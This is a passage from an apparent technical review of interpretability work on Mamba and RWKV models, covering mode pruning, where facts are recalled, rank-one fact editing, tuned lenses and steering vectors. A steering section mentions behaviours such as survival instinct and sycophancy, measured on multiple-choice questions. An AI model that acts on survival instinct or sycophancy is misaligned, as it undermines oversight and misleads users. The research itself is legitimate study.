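Deleting either mode alone increases the error by 1. Deleting both increases it by only 1 + 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.2, because the two mostly cancelled each other. If the −0.9 terms were +0.9, deleting both would increase the error by 3.8, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. Each mode's individual score is 1 in both cases, so those scores alone can't predict the effect of deleting both.

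Bhattacharya checked the formula by masking modes in running layers. Over 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of modes, the median discrepancy was about one part in a million. The formula is exact for a channel's output in the original Mamba, but it doesn't give the effect on the model's predictions, because later layers respond to the error in complicated ways. In Mamba-2, it holds only up to the normalisation after the gate, which mixes the contributions.

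The same algebra would work for whole channels. In the original Mamba, the last matrix of a layer multiplies each channel's gated output y_c(t) by a fixed list of weights w_c and adds the results to the residual stream. Deleting a set of channels would therefore cost the sum, over all pairs c and d in the set, of

(w_c · w_d) · Σₜ y_c(t) · y_d(t)

This would show how unequal a layer's channels are and how often they cancel or duplicate each other. Bhattacharya reports it only for modes.

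### The important modes change with the text

The diagonal of G gives each mode's energy, which is its summed squared contribution. Bhattacharya computed an effective number of modes by squaring the sum of the energies and dividing by the sum of their squares. For example, four modes with equal energy count as 4, while four with energies of 97, 1, 1 and 1 count as 1.06. In the original Mamba models and Falcon-Mamba, modes have very unequal energies within any one passage. The typical channel has 16 modes, but its effective number is about two in the first and last layers and between five and eight in the middle layers.

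The important modes differ from passage to passage, however. In the most affected layer of each model, keeping a fixed half of the modes gave roughly twice the error of choosing a half for each passage. Each passage was 1,024 tokens of English prose, code or technical text, and Bhattacharya chose the fixed half by ranking modes on separate passages. Membership in the important half varied most among the slowest modes, which hold information from the preceding text.

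The shift affects the model's predictions too. This table gives the perplexity with half the modes deleted, without retraining:

| Model | Nothing deleted | Fixed half kept | Half chosen for each passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |
| Mamba-2 780M | 8.07 | 8.53 | 7.33 |

On the same text, the fixed choice made by *GHOST* gave 8.77 for the last model.

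The pruned models in the final column beat the intact ones, but only because the selection uses the text the model must then predict. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each passage and tested on the second half, this advantage disappeared. For Mamba-130M, perplexity was 11.69, compared with 12.19 for the fixed half of the modes and 10.37 for the intact model. That recovers about a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed half, and the best set of modes changes within a few hundred tokens.

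Fixed rankings still work far better than random selection. In Mamba-130M, keeping a random half of the modes gave a perplexity of 127, while keeping the half that were active at the most timesteps gave 52.5. But a fixed ranking averages over inputs, so a mode that is vital for code but inactive in prose gets a middling rank.

The measured effect of pruning also depends on the test. Keeping a fixed half of the modes of the 790-million-parameter Mamba lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA from 0.63 to 0.41, but had almost no effect on two question-answering tasks that depend less on long memory. These measurements concern modes within a channel, so they don't prove that the important channels also change. But they make it risky to treat a channel ranking from one collection of text as a property of the model.

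### Does an important channel have a meaning?

A channel can hold most of a layer's energy without distinguishing between inputs. Suppose a model writes (3, 1) into two channels for French text and (3, −1) for code. The first channel's squared value is always 9 and the second's is always 1, so the first holds 90% of the energy. But the first channel is 3 in both cases, so only the second separates French from code, and a pruner that ranks by energy would delete the second first. A score that measures each channel's effect on the model's loss would avoid this mistake if the loss depended on the difference between French and code.

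In this example the first channel matters because of its scale. The extreme activations seen in quantization work would raise a channel's energy score in the same way. A fixed number could replace a large but constant output, as with the neurons that Yavuz studied. Of the methods that Ghattas and colleagues tested, only the one for whole heads makes this replacement. It preserved Phi-Mamba well but didn't help Mamba-2, so losing constant outputs can't explain all the damage. Subtracting each channel's average before computing its energy would be a simple improvement for finding the channels that carry information.

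Finding that importance is concentrated in a few channels doesn't show that channels are better units than directions. If two channels always have equal values, each holds half of their combined energy, while the direction (1, 1) holds all of it. For the squared error in a layer's output, the best ten directions can never do worse than the best ten channels on the text used to choose them, because keeping ten channels is one way of keeping ten directions. Directions would therefore win or tie even if every channel had a single clear meaning. A fair test would choose channels and directions on one set of texts, measure the loss on another, and check whether deleting a unit damages one ability or many.

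If Mamba's channels are much more unequal in importance than randomly rotated coordinates, its channel axes are special. Random rotations usually even out such differences. For example, rotating the French and code example by 45 degrees changes the average energies from 9 and 1 to 5 and 5. Even if the axes are special, the cause could be the training algorithm, as it may be for the extreme residual coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found.

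The pruning studies above don't compare channels with rotated directions. The closest method they draw on is balanced truncation, from control theory. It changes the coordinates of a memory so that each new coordinate is as easy to write to as to read from, then deletes the weakest. *GHOST* borrows the idea of combining the two properties but doesn't rotate the modes. Bhattacharya tried this type of score on Mamba-130M, also without rotating the modes, and it did slightly worse than plain energy, with a perplexity of 14.52 against 14.16.

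Mamba-2 would be a convenient place to try real rotations, because all the modes of a head decay at the same rate. Applying one rotation to B and C just before the recurrence leaves the output unchanged:

(H·R)(C·R)ᵀ = H·Cᵀ

An experimenter could then delete half of the rotated modes and compare the loss with *GHOST*'s. If a well-chosen rotation barely helped on new text, that would support treating the original modes as units. The corresponding test for channels would have to rotate them after the gate, where only a linear projection remains in the original Mamba.

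All the models in these studies use Mamba or Mamba-2 layers, so the results are not direct evidence about RWKV. Bhattacharya's formula should also apply to the readout of RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, where a value coordinate's output is also a sum over memory cells that don't affect one another. In RWKV-7, the effect of leaving a cell out of the readout could still be calculated exactly, but deleting the cell from the memory would also change the other cells. RWKV-4 has no separate modes to rank, so the obvious experiment there is to prune whole channels and compare the results with a random baseline and, ideally, a rotated one.

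## Where does Mamba recall a fact?

Pruning shows how much a model loses without a unit, but not what the unit did. Factual recall allows a sharper test, because a researcher can pick one fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport, and look for the parts of the model that change the answer. Most of the evidence on Mamba comes from two studies. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of about the same size. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut the connections between chosen tokens in Mamba, Mamba-2 and several transformers.

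### An early site and a late site

Both studies adapt methods from research on transformers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, then restored one internal vector at a time to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

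Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject instead of adding noise, because noise can put a model into states that no real text produces. They also divided the recovered probability by the lost probability, which Meng and colleagues did not. In the earlier example, where Pelé replaced Michael Jordan, a patch recovered 0.35 of the 0.7 that was lost, so the indirect effect was 0.5. For a fact to which the model assigns a lower probability, the clean, corrupted and patched runs might give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The patch recovers 0.1 of the 0.2 that was lost, so the indirect effect is again 0.5. The division keeps the facts with the highest probabilities from dominating the average.

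They applied this to 400 facts from six relations, including capitals, occupations and company headquarters. Patching the whole residual stream at one layer and one token had a large effect at two sites. The early site is in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Jordan". The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, "played".

The late site was inevitable, because the model predicts its answer from that position and a patch in a late layer restores almost the whole computation. The early site is more informative because it suggests that the model retrieves information about Jordan before it processes the rest of the question. Up to about layer 46 of 64, patching has a strong effect only at the subject's last token. After that, the effect becomes negligible there and jumps to 1 at the end of the prompt. This shift is sharper in Mamba than in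 Pythia.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early site is at the subject's last token because the model reads from left to right and can't recognise a name before reaching its last token. But reading order can't be the whole explanation, because *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early site at the same token in models that generate text by filling in masked positions, not from left to right.

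Transformers don't all recall facts in the same way, which also limits the comparison with Mamba. The resemblances found in these experiments are to GPT-2 and Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the feed-forward blocks do.

### Which part of the layer does the recalling?

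In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward blocks at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points of probability, while restoring attention there recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to where it is used. Pythia's feed-forward blocks also have their effect at the last subject token and not at the end of the prompt.

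Mamba has no feed-forward blocks, so Sen Sharma and colleagues patched three vectors inside its layers, in windows of ten layers at a time:

- **The recurrence's output** had a strong effect only at the late site, as attention does in GPT-2.
- **The gate** had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but the effect was very weak.
- **The layer's output**, which the layer adds to the residual stream, had a strong effect at both sites.

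So no part of a Mamba layer acts strongly at the early site alone, as feed-forward blocks do in Pythia.

The layer's output has a strong early effect that neither the recurrence's output nor the gate has, even though it is just the product of the two passed through the output projection. Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the effects of the recurrence's output and the gate from the effect of the layer's output, and much of the early effect remained. They attribute the remainder to the output projection.

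But the output projection is the same matrix in the Jordan and Pelé runs, so a patch can't restore anything in it. The remainder more likely comes from multiplying the recurrence output by the gate. Suppose that in one channel both values are 0 for Pelé, while for Jordan the recurrence output is 2 and the gate is 3. The product is then 0 for Pelé and 6 for Jordan. Restoring only one of the two values leaves the product at 0, but restoring both brings it back to 6. Later nonlinear steps could also contribute to the remainder. If the multiplication accounts for most of it, the early site depends on a step that handles every channel separately, and that would be a good reason to look for facts in single channels there. Patching the gated products of a few channels at a time would test this.

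Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment that blocked paths. They restored the residual stream at one layer and token from the Jordan run, but kept the recurrence's output at that token at its Pelé values in every layer. If the restored vector then loses its effect, the effect must have passed through the recurrence. They did the same for the gate and for the layer's output.

At the last subject token, blocking the layer's output, the gate or the recurrence greatly reduced the effect of patches made before layer 27 or 28. Blocking the output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrence. At the end of the prompt, blocking the recurrence or the layer's output reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50.

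As expected, holding the layer's output fixed had the largest effect, because it also blocks everything the recurrence and gate would have contributed at that token. The more useful finding is that the recurrence and gate both matter at the early site. The roles of the components within Mamba's layers are less clearly separated than in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the feed-forward modules removed the effect of the lowest layers and blocking attention had no comparable result.

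### Rewriting a fact

If a matrix helps to recall a fact, changing the matrix should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a matrix W as a lookup table that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To give a subject a new fact, the method

1. runs the model on the subject after various random openings and averages the matrix's input at the subject's last token, which gives the key k;
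2. searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it continues "[subject] is a";
3. changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the inputs that the matrix usually receives, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

Here is a small case in which C is the identity matrix. Let W also be the identity, so that it returns every input unchanged, and let the key be (0.6, 0.8) and the new value (2, 0). The formula gives

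W′ = [1.84, 1.12; −0.48, 0.36]

with a semicolon between the rows. This matrix turns (0.6, 0.8) into (2, 0), as intended. The perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) still comes out as (0.8, −0.6). An input that partly overlaps with the key changes in proportion to the overlap, so similar subjects are the ones most at risk.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the method on each of Mamba's three large projections, which produce the channels, the gate and the output. They used 2,000 false facts from the CounterFact collection, such as that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England. The score is the harmonic mean of three rates: how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, how often this carries over to paraphrases, and how often similar subjects keep their own answers. A harmonic mean drops sharply if one rate is poor. For example, rates of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50 give a score of 0.73,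 while their ordinary average is 0.80.

| Matrix edited | Result |
|---|---|
| Channel projection | High scores in some early and middle layers, but poor carry-over to paraphrases in the earliest layers |
| Gate projection | High scores in many layers, with sudden drops in the middle of the model and a decline after about layer 43 |
| Output projection | Best overall, with a decline after about layer 43 |

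On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues say that the layers where the gate projection is unpredictable come after layer 30. The decline after layer 43 fits the patching results, in which the subject's last token is losing its influence on the answer by that point.

The edit's success is evidence about directions more than about channels. The key for the output projection is the list of all 5,120 gated channel values at the subject's last token, and the edit responds to a weighted combination of them. It would work even if no single channel was specifically related to Macron. But the method constructs this direction itself, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model was already using it.

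A successful edit also doesn't show where the original fact was. In transformers, Peter Hase and colleagues changed facts by editing weights far from where tracing had located those facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give this discrepancy as a motive for their own study of recall. Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that such edits suppress the old knowledge rather than overwrite it. In Mamba, edits to three different matrices succeed over a wide range of layers, which also suggests that success doesn't reveal the fact's original location. The bar for success is also low, because an edit counts as effective even if the new answer has a probability of only 0.02 and the old one 0.01.

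No later study seems to have edited facts in Mamba's weights, and none seems to have tried it in RWKV.

### Can one linear map stand in for a relation?

Suppose the vector at the early site already contains many facts about Jordan. The model still has to extract the one that the question asks for. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested how simple this step is by replacing it with a linear map:

F(s) ≈ β·J·s + b

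Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and F(s) is the vector from which the model reads its answer. The matrix J records how the output changes with small changes in s, averaged over five examples of the relation, and b is an offset computed from the same examples. The layer, the scale β, and the number of independent directions to keep in J were chosen by searching for the best values. If this approximation holds for "plays the sport", the same matrix and offset should map Jordan to basketball and Pelé to soccer.

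The map recovered more than half of the model's answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers. Relations with few possible answers score higher partly by chance, since guessing between two answers is right about half the time.

The two models therefore look alike here. For some relations, though not most, a set of directions in the residual stream explains much of the answer. The experiment gives no evidence about channels inside the layer, because the map goes directly from one residual vector to another.

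### Cutting one token off from another

Information about Jordan has to move from the subject to the end of the prompt somewhere between the early and late sites. In a transformer, researchers can find where this happens by setting the attention from one token to another to zero. Geva and colleagues introduced this technique, called attention knockout, for studying factual recall. Sen Sharma and colleagues thought it would be hard to do the same in Mamba.

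The recurrence itself is not the obstacle. The weight that a channel's output at token i gives to its input at token j is

M(i, j) = C(i) · [product of the decays after token j, up to token i] · B(j)

In the three-token example near the start of this report, the final output of −2.51 was the sum of 0.18, 0.01 and −2.7. Cutting the third token off from the first removes the 0.18 and leaves −2.69. This doesn't change the memory, so a fourth token could still read what the first one wrote.

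The obstacle is the convolution before the recurrence. It blends each token with the three before it, so the three tokens after "Jordan" also carry some of Jordan's information into the memory. A nonlinear function, SiLU, sits between the convolution and the recurrence, which makes it hard to work out how much of a later token's input comes from Jordan. When Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the direct term, the model could often still access the token they had tried to cut off.

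They settled for a less precise method, replacing the whole input to the convolution at chosen tokens, in windows of ten layers, with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks information flow from those tokens to every later token, not just the last. It also changes the timestep, B and C at the chosen tokens, so it may alter how much older content the memory keeps there.

Across 700 facts, blocking the subject did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where the patching results show the shift from the early site to the late one. Blocking only the subject's last token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, cut the right answer's probability by up to half in the early and middle layers.

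Endy and colleagues used the finer cut despite the leak through the convolution, which they did not correct. They set M(i, j) to zero for chosen pairs of tokens, in windows of nine consecutive layers. They argue that this simple version reproduces what attention knockout finds in transformers. The leak probably makes their estimates too low, because some of the subject's information still gets through, but it shouldn't create an effect where there is none.

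The experiment used 672 CounterFact facts that every model in the main comparison answered correctly. In all the models, blocking information from the subject to the last token clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, and the drop was largest roughly 70% of the way through the layers. In a 64-layer Mamba that is around layer 45, so two different interventions point to the same place for the movement of the subject's information. This is the best-supported location in the literature on recall in Mamba.

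Results for the other tokens varied more across models. GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token, unlike the Mamba models. GPT-2's last token depended on a direct connection to the words that specify the relation mainly in the early layers, while in Mamba and Mamba-2 it depended on that connection in the later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the relation's words did damage in Mamba's early and middle layers, but they blocked those words from all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues blocked them only from the last. Both results would follow if these words first influence one another and the result reaches the last token later.

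### A cut that makes the model more certain

The strangest result is that cutting the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba raises the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it was before. The cut removes the token's own write from what the recurrence reads out at that token, although the token still acts through the gate and the residual stream. In the three-token example, this would leave only 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. Cutting the connection in windows a little before the end makes the answer worse, as one would expect.

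Endy and colleagues traced the rise to the final layer alone. It occurs in the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba but not in Mamba-2, and they left its cause to future work.

Perhaps the final layer normally spreads some probability over other plausible continuations, and the cut stops it from doing so. This is hard to tell apart from better recall because the model's top prediction is already right for all 672 facts, so anything that makes the model more certain of its top prediction also raises the probability of the right answer. Repeating the cut on facts that the model gets wrong would settle the question. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also rise to nearly 1, the final layer affects confidence and not knowledge.

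### Do slow channels carry the subject?

Endy and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to comparing channels with features. They sorted each layer's channels by learned decay rate, then cut the path from the subject to the last token in only the third with the slowest decay or only the third with the fastest.

Cutting the slowest third of the channels did about as much damage as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third did almost none. The pattern held in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, including the smaller versions of Mamba and Mamba-2.

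This is direct evidence that differences between channels matter for recalling facts. It also agrees with the list experiments on Falcon-Mamba, in which wiping slow channels damaged recall of the first item. But the result for the fast channels was largely predictable. A fast channel loses nearly all of what was written to it at the subject within a few tokens, so there is almost no connection to the subject left to cut.

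Distance also explains why slow and fast channels differ only for the subject. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token off from the relation's words or from itself, slow and fast channels gave similar results. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the relation's words come at the end, so even fast channels have lost little of that information.

Less predictably, cutting the slowest third of the channels alone does as much damage as cutting all of them. The middle third apparently adds little. The slow third is therefore necessary for the normal answer, but it may not be sufficient. To show that it is, one would cut the other two thirds and check that the model still gives its normal answer.

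The sorting is also rough. It adds up a decay factor for every mode of a channel, with the timestep left out:

exp(A₁) + exp(A₂) + … + exp(A₁₆)

With Gu and Dao's initial decay rates, the slowest mode alone accounts for 63% of this total. A channel can therefore count as slow because of one or two modes, whereas the test in the list experiments required 70% of its modes to retain their content. A channel with slow rates can also forget quickly if its timestep is large. In Mamba-2, the sorting can distinguish heads but not the channels within a head.

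A third of the channels in the largest Mamba is about 1,700 per layer, or 15,000 over a window of nine layers. The experiment didn't test a random third of the channels or rotated mixtures of the slow channels, so it can't show whether particular slow channels carry the subject or whether the subject is spread over everything that decays slowly enough. Endy and colleagues also note that their method doesn't identify what information passes through the connections it cuts.

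### Reading the memory on the way

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, estimated which words each layer's recurrent state makes the model more likely to produce later. They did this by averaging the effect of small changes to the state over 1,000 texts. In one example, they asked the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and the prompt doesn't mention Seattle.

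From the end of "Needle" to the last token of the prompt, "Seattle" ranked first among all words in the recurrent state of layer 28. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the last token in a later layer. One would expect this if the model recalls the city at the end of the name, keeps it in memory, and retrieves it at the late site.

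A second example doesn't fit. The model correctly gave 5 as the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" showed up in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state. Either the model worked out the month only at the end, or the recurrent state held it in a form that this method can't detect.

Changing the memory's contents rarely changed the answer as intended. Wang and Reid replaced the intermediate idea with another, in both the residual stream and the recurrent state, on 90 of these two-step questions. Mamba-2 then gave the answer implied by the new idea on only 7 of them, though the unedited model answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly. An earlier version of the edit, which changed only the recurrent state, succeeded once.

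These are directions that mix many memory cells. They give the Seattle example a more specific label than "slow channels", but an example of a readable word is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer.

### One prompt in RWKV

The only causal trace of RWKV covers a single prompt. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Peng and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through a version 4 model with 430 million parameters. They added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had, then restored the states and activations of one layer at one token.

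In their reading of the result, the model retrieves the fact in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel". Layer 20 then plays the main role in carrying it forward through the text, and at the final word, "of", the fact passes to the last layer. This resembles the two sites in Mamba, except that retrieval comes before the end of the subject. The early retrieval makes sense here because "Eiffel" already reveals the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues noticed the same thing in Mamba, where blocking only "Tower" leaves most of the useful information in place.

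The same appendix plots the decay of every channel in a smaller RWKV, with 169 million parameters. Several channels in the last layers keep almost everything from token to token, and many in the first layer keep almost nothing. Slowly decaying channels in the late layers could plausibly be how layer 20 carries Paris forward. But the two plots come from different models, and Peng and colleagues say the pattern of decays comes partly from how they started the training.

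One prompt can't establish where RWKV recalls facts in general. RWKV version 4 would still be a good model for repeating the test on slow and fast channels, because each channel's decay is fixed. Cutting off a token would mean removing its term from both of a channel's running sums.

### How finely has anyone located a fact?

| Experiment | Tokens | Layers at once | What changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
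| Patching the residual stream, Mamba | One | One | All 2,560 residual coordinates |
| Patching inside the layer, Mamba | One | Ten | The full recurrence output, gate or layer output |
| Rank-one editing, Mamba | Key from the subject's last token | One | One matrix, along one direction of its input |
| Linear map for a relation, Mamba | From the subject to the answer | From one layer to the end | The whole residual vector |
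| Cutting token pairs, Mamba and Mamba-2 | Chosen pairs | Usually nine | All channels |
| Cutting by decay, Mamba and Mamba-2 | From the subject to the last token | Nine | A third of the channels |
| Causal trace, RWKV-4 | One, in one prompt | One | All the layer's states and activations |

None of these experiments identifies a single channel or dictionary feature that holds a fact. The factual ablations by Mohan and colleagues don't either, because they removed sets of residual coordinates without removing random sets for comparison.

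In the original Mamba, a much finer experiment is possible. Within one layer, what the last token T receives from a subject token j through channel c is

SiLU(z_c(T)) · M_c(T, j) · x_c(j)

multiplied by that channel's fixed list of weights in the output projection. These contributions simply add up over channels. A researcher could therefore take layers 43 to 48, rank the channels by how far each one moves the residual stream from "soccer" towards "basketball", and patch only the top ten from the Jordan run into the Pelé run. If ten channels restored much of the answer, and ten random mixtures of equally slow channels did not, that would be good evidence that particular channels carry the fact. It would be worth ranking the channels in a second way as well, since *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* found in Mamba-2 that one probe can miss units that matter just as much.

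## Do the tuned lens, probes and steering vectors work on Mamba and RWKV?

Researchers use patching and knockout experiments to find the layer and token where a fact matters. They use three other methods from transformer research to find directions in the residual stream. The tuned lens converts a layer's vector into a prediction of the next token, a probe reads a property from the vector, and a steering vector changes it. Paulo and colleagues tried all three in 2024, in the first broad test of whether transformer interpretability methods also work on recurrent models.

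| Method | Mamba | RWKV | Transformers for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | 790M, 1.4B, 2.8B | Version 4, 3B | Pythia |
| Steering vectors | 2.8B | Version 5, 7B | BTLM-3B, Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Truth probes | 2.8B | Not tested | BTLM-3B |

BTLM-3B is the best match for Mamba in the steering and probing experiments because the two models are about the same size and were trained on the same dataset.

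Paulo and colleagues concluded that most of the methods work without modification. But in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers among the open problems in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A language model makes its prediction by normalising the last residual vector and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can apply this final step early. This is the logit lens:

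scores = Norm(h) · W

where h is the residual vector at some layer. It works badly if that layer represents things in a different form from the last one. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned translator, a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

scores = Norm(A·h + b) · W

Training adjusts A and b until the scores imply nearly the same probabilities as the model's final output. The model itself doesn't change.

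In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. So these models also seem to refine a prediction of the next token from layer to layer. At the same relative depth, perplexity was higher for Mamba than for RWKV-4 or Pythia at every size Paulo and colleagues compared.

Mamba's earliest layers decode to the token the model has just read, not to the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to tied embeddings, meaning Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. Suppose the table has (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "barks". After Mamba reads "dog", the residual stream starts at (1, 0), which scores 1 for "dog" and 0 for "barks".

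This explanation works well for the logit lens but is less convincing for the tuned lens, which also returned input tokens in the early layers of Mamba-130M. A translator that swaps the two coordinates would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and predict "barks". Training should favour such a translator if "barks" often follows "dog". Perhaps the early translators stayed too close to their starting point, which is usually the identity matrix.

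The effect also appears in transformers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) measures how often each layer of a transformer decodes to the current token and how often to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the switch from the current token to the next happens around layer 17 of 26, and Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also switch relatively late.

A lens can also miss information that a classifier can detect at the same layer. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) compares the two in Mamba-2, using prompts about capitals, languages, chemical elements, writers and colours. At layer 3, a classifier identified the category with 94% accuracy, while the logit lens returned fragments such as "dust" and "undle". The lens returned words related to the category, such as "located" for capitals, only around layer 27. The classifier's early accuracy is not very surprising, since the wording of a prompt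 probably reveals its category.

### A better prediction is not a better view of the concepts

In September 2026, Wang and Reid compared several lenses on the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. They used questions with a known intermediate idea, such as Seattle in the question about the Space Needle. They scored each idea by its best rank among all words at any layer, giving 1 for rank 1, about 0.5 for rank 10 and 0 for ranks outside the top 100. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a vector makes more likely later in the text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it for transformers in 2026, and Wang and Reid extended it from the residual stream to the recurrent state.

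| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Several languages | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Word association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 |
| Correcting typos | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 |

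The tuned lens beats the logit lens on only three of the six tasks here, compared with five in Pythia-2.8B. Paulo and colleagues measured how well a lens predicts the next token, so their results don't contradict this. Seattle is an intermediate step toward the answer, and training a translator to match the final output doesn't reward it for preserving such steps.

The recurrent state gives the best score on every task. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before reading them, its scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so on most tasks its advantage doesn't come merely from having more numbers to search. The evidence is weakest for poetry, where the score fell from 0.101 to 0.049. A lens on the residual stream therefore works in Mamba-2 but misses much of what the model carries forward.

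### Steering the residual stream

To make a steering vector, Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Each question appeared twice, once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the difference between the average residual vectors at the answer letter:

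v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

The researchers first fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV-5 and BTLM on the same set of chat conversations so that the models would answer such questions. They then multiplied the steering vector v by a number m, usually between −3 and 3, added the result to the residual stream at one layer, and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed.

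Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model, but the effects were modest. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed in either model. Among the larger models, RWKV-5 responded less than Llama-2 on some behaviours but more predictably. A larger multiplier sometimes reversed the effect in Llama-2, while in RWKV-5 positive and negative multipliers had consistent effects across layers.

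These numbers are probably somewhat high, because Paulo and colleagues chose the best layer for each multiplier. They also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some of the smaller changes could come from general disruption of the model. Llama-2 is a weaker comparison than BTLM because Meta used its own method to train it for chat. The safest conclusion is that difference-of-means steering has some effect in both recurrent architectures, roughly as much as in a matched transformer.

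Adding a steering vector can introduce a pattern that the current text doesn't produce. Mohan and colleagues instead multiplied coordinates that were already active.

### Steering the recurrent state

In a recurrent model, it is also possible to intervene on the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the state and added it there, a method they call state steering. In Mamba 2.8B, the state has 81,920 numbers per layer (5,120 channels with 16 modes each), compared with 2,560 residual coordinates.

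Experimenters usually add a steering vector at every token. A change to the model's state persists, so adding the vector once, just before the response, can be enough. Paulo and colleagues did this with RWKV-5, using the difference between the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". When asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. Another vector, from instructions to write about hate and about love, produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are selected examples, but the switch to French is clear.

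Because the state's cells decay at different rates, only the part of the added vector in slowly decaying cells should last long. Paulo and colleagues didn't check which cells kept the output in French. In RWKV-5 each cell's decay rate is fixed, so an experimenter could add the vector only to the slowest third of the cells and see whether the story still comes out in French. This would show whether the slow cells are enough, but not whether any single cell represents French.

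On the multiple-choice questions, steering both the state and the residual stream changed behaviour only slightly more than steering one of them, and less than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state. Later layers write the altered residual vector into their own states, so steering the state as well partly repeats the residual steering.

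Part of the shortfall could come from measuring in probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but this effect is small for a behaviour that starts at 50%. If two interventions each raise it to 65% and their effects add perfectly in log-odds, together they raise it to 77.5%, compared with 80% if the percentage points added. That 2.5-point difference is too small to explain a second intervention that adds almost nothing. The effect would be larger for behaviours that start near 0 or 100%.

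Wang and Reid obtained much larger effects with a more forceful method. They steered the model from one word to another, for example from Canada to Brazil after a request to name a country. If a and b are the directions for the old and new words, both of length 1, the edit is

x′ = x + |x·a| · (b − a)

They applied it at every token of the prompt and across the middle half of the layers, whereas Paulo and colleagues steered one layer at a time. They counted it as a success if the new word, which had ranked below tenth, entered the top five. Nemotron-3.5 is an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

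| Model | Residual stream only | Recurrent state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 97% | 79% | 100% |

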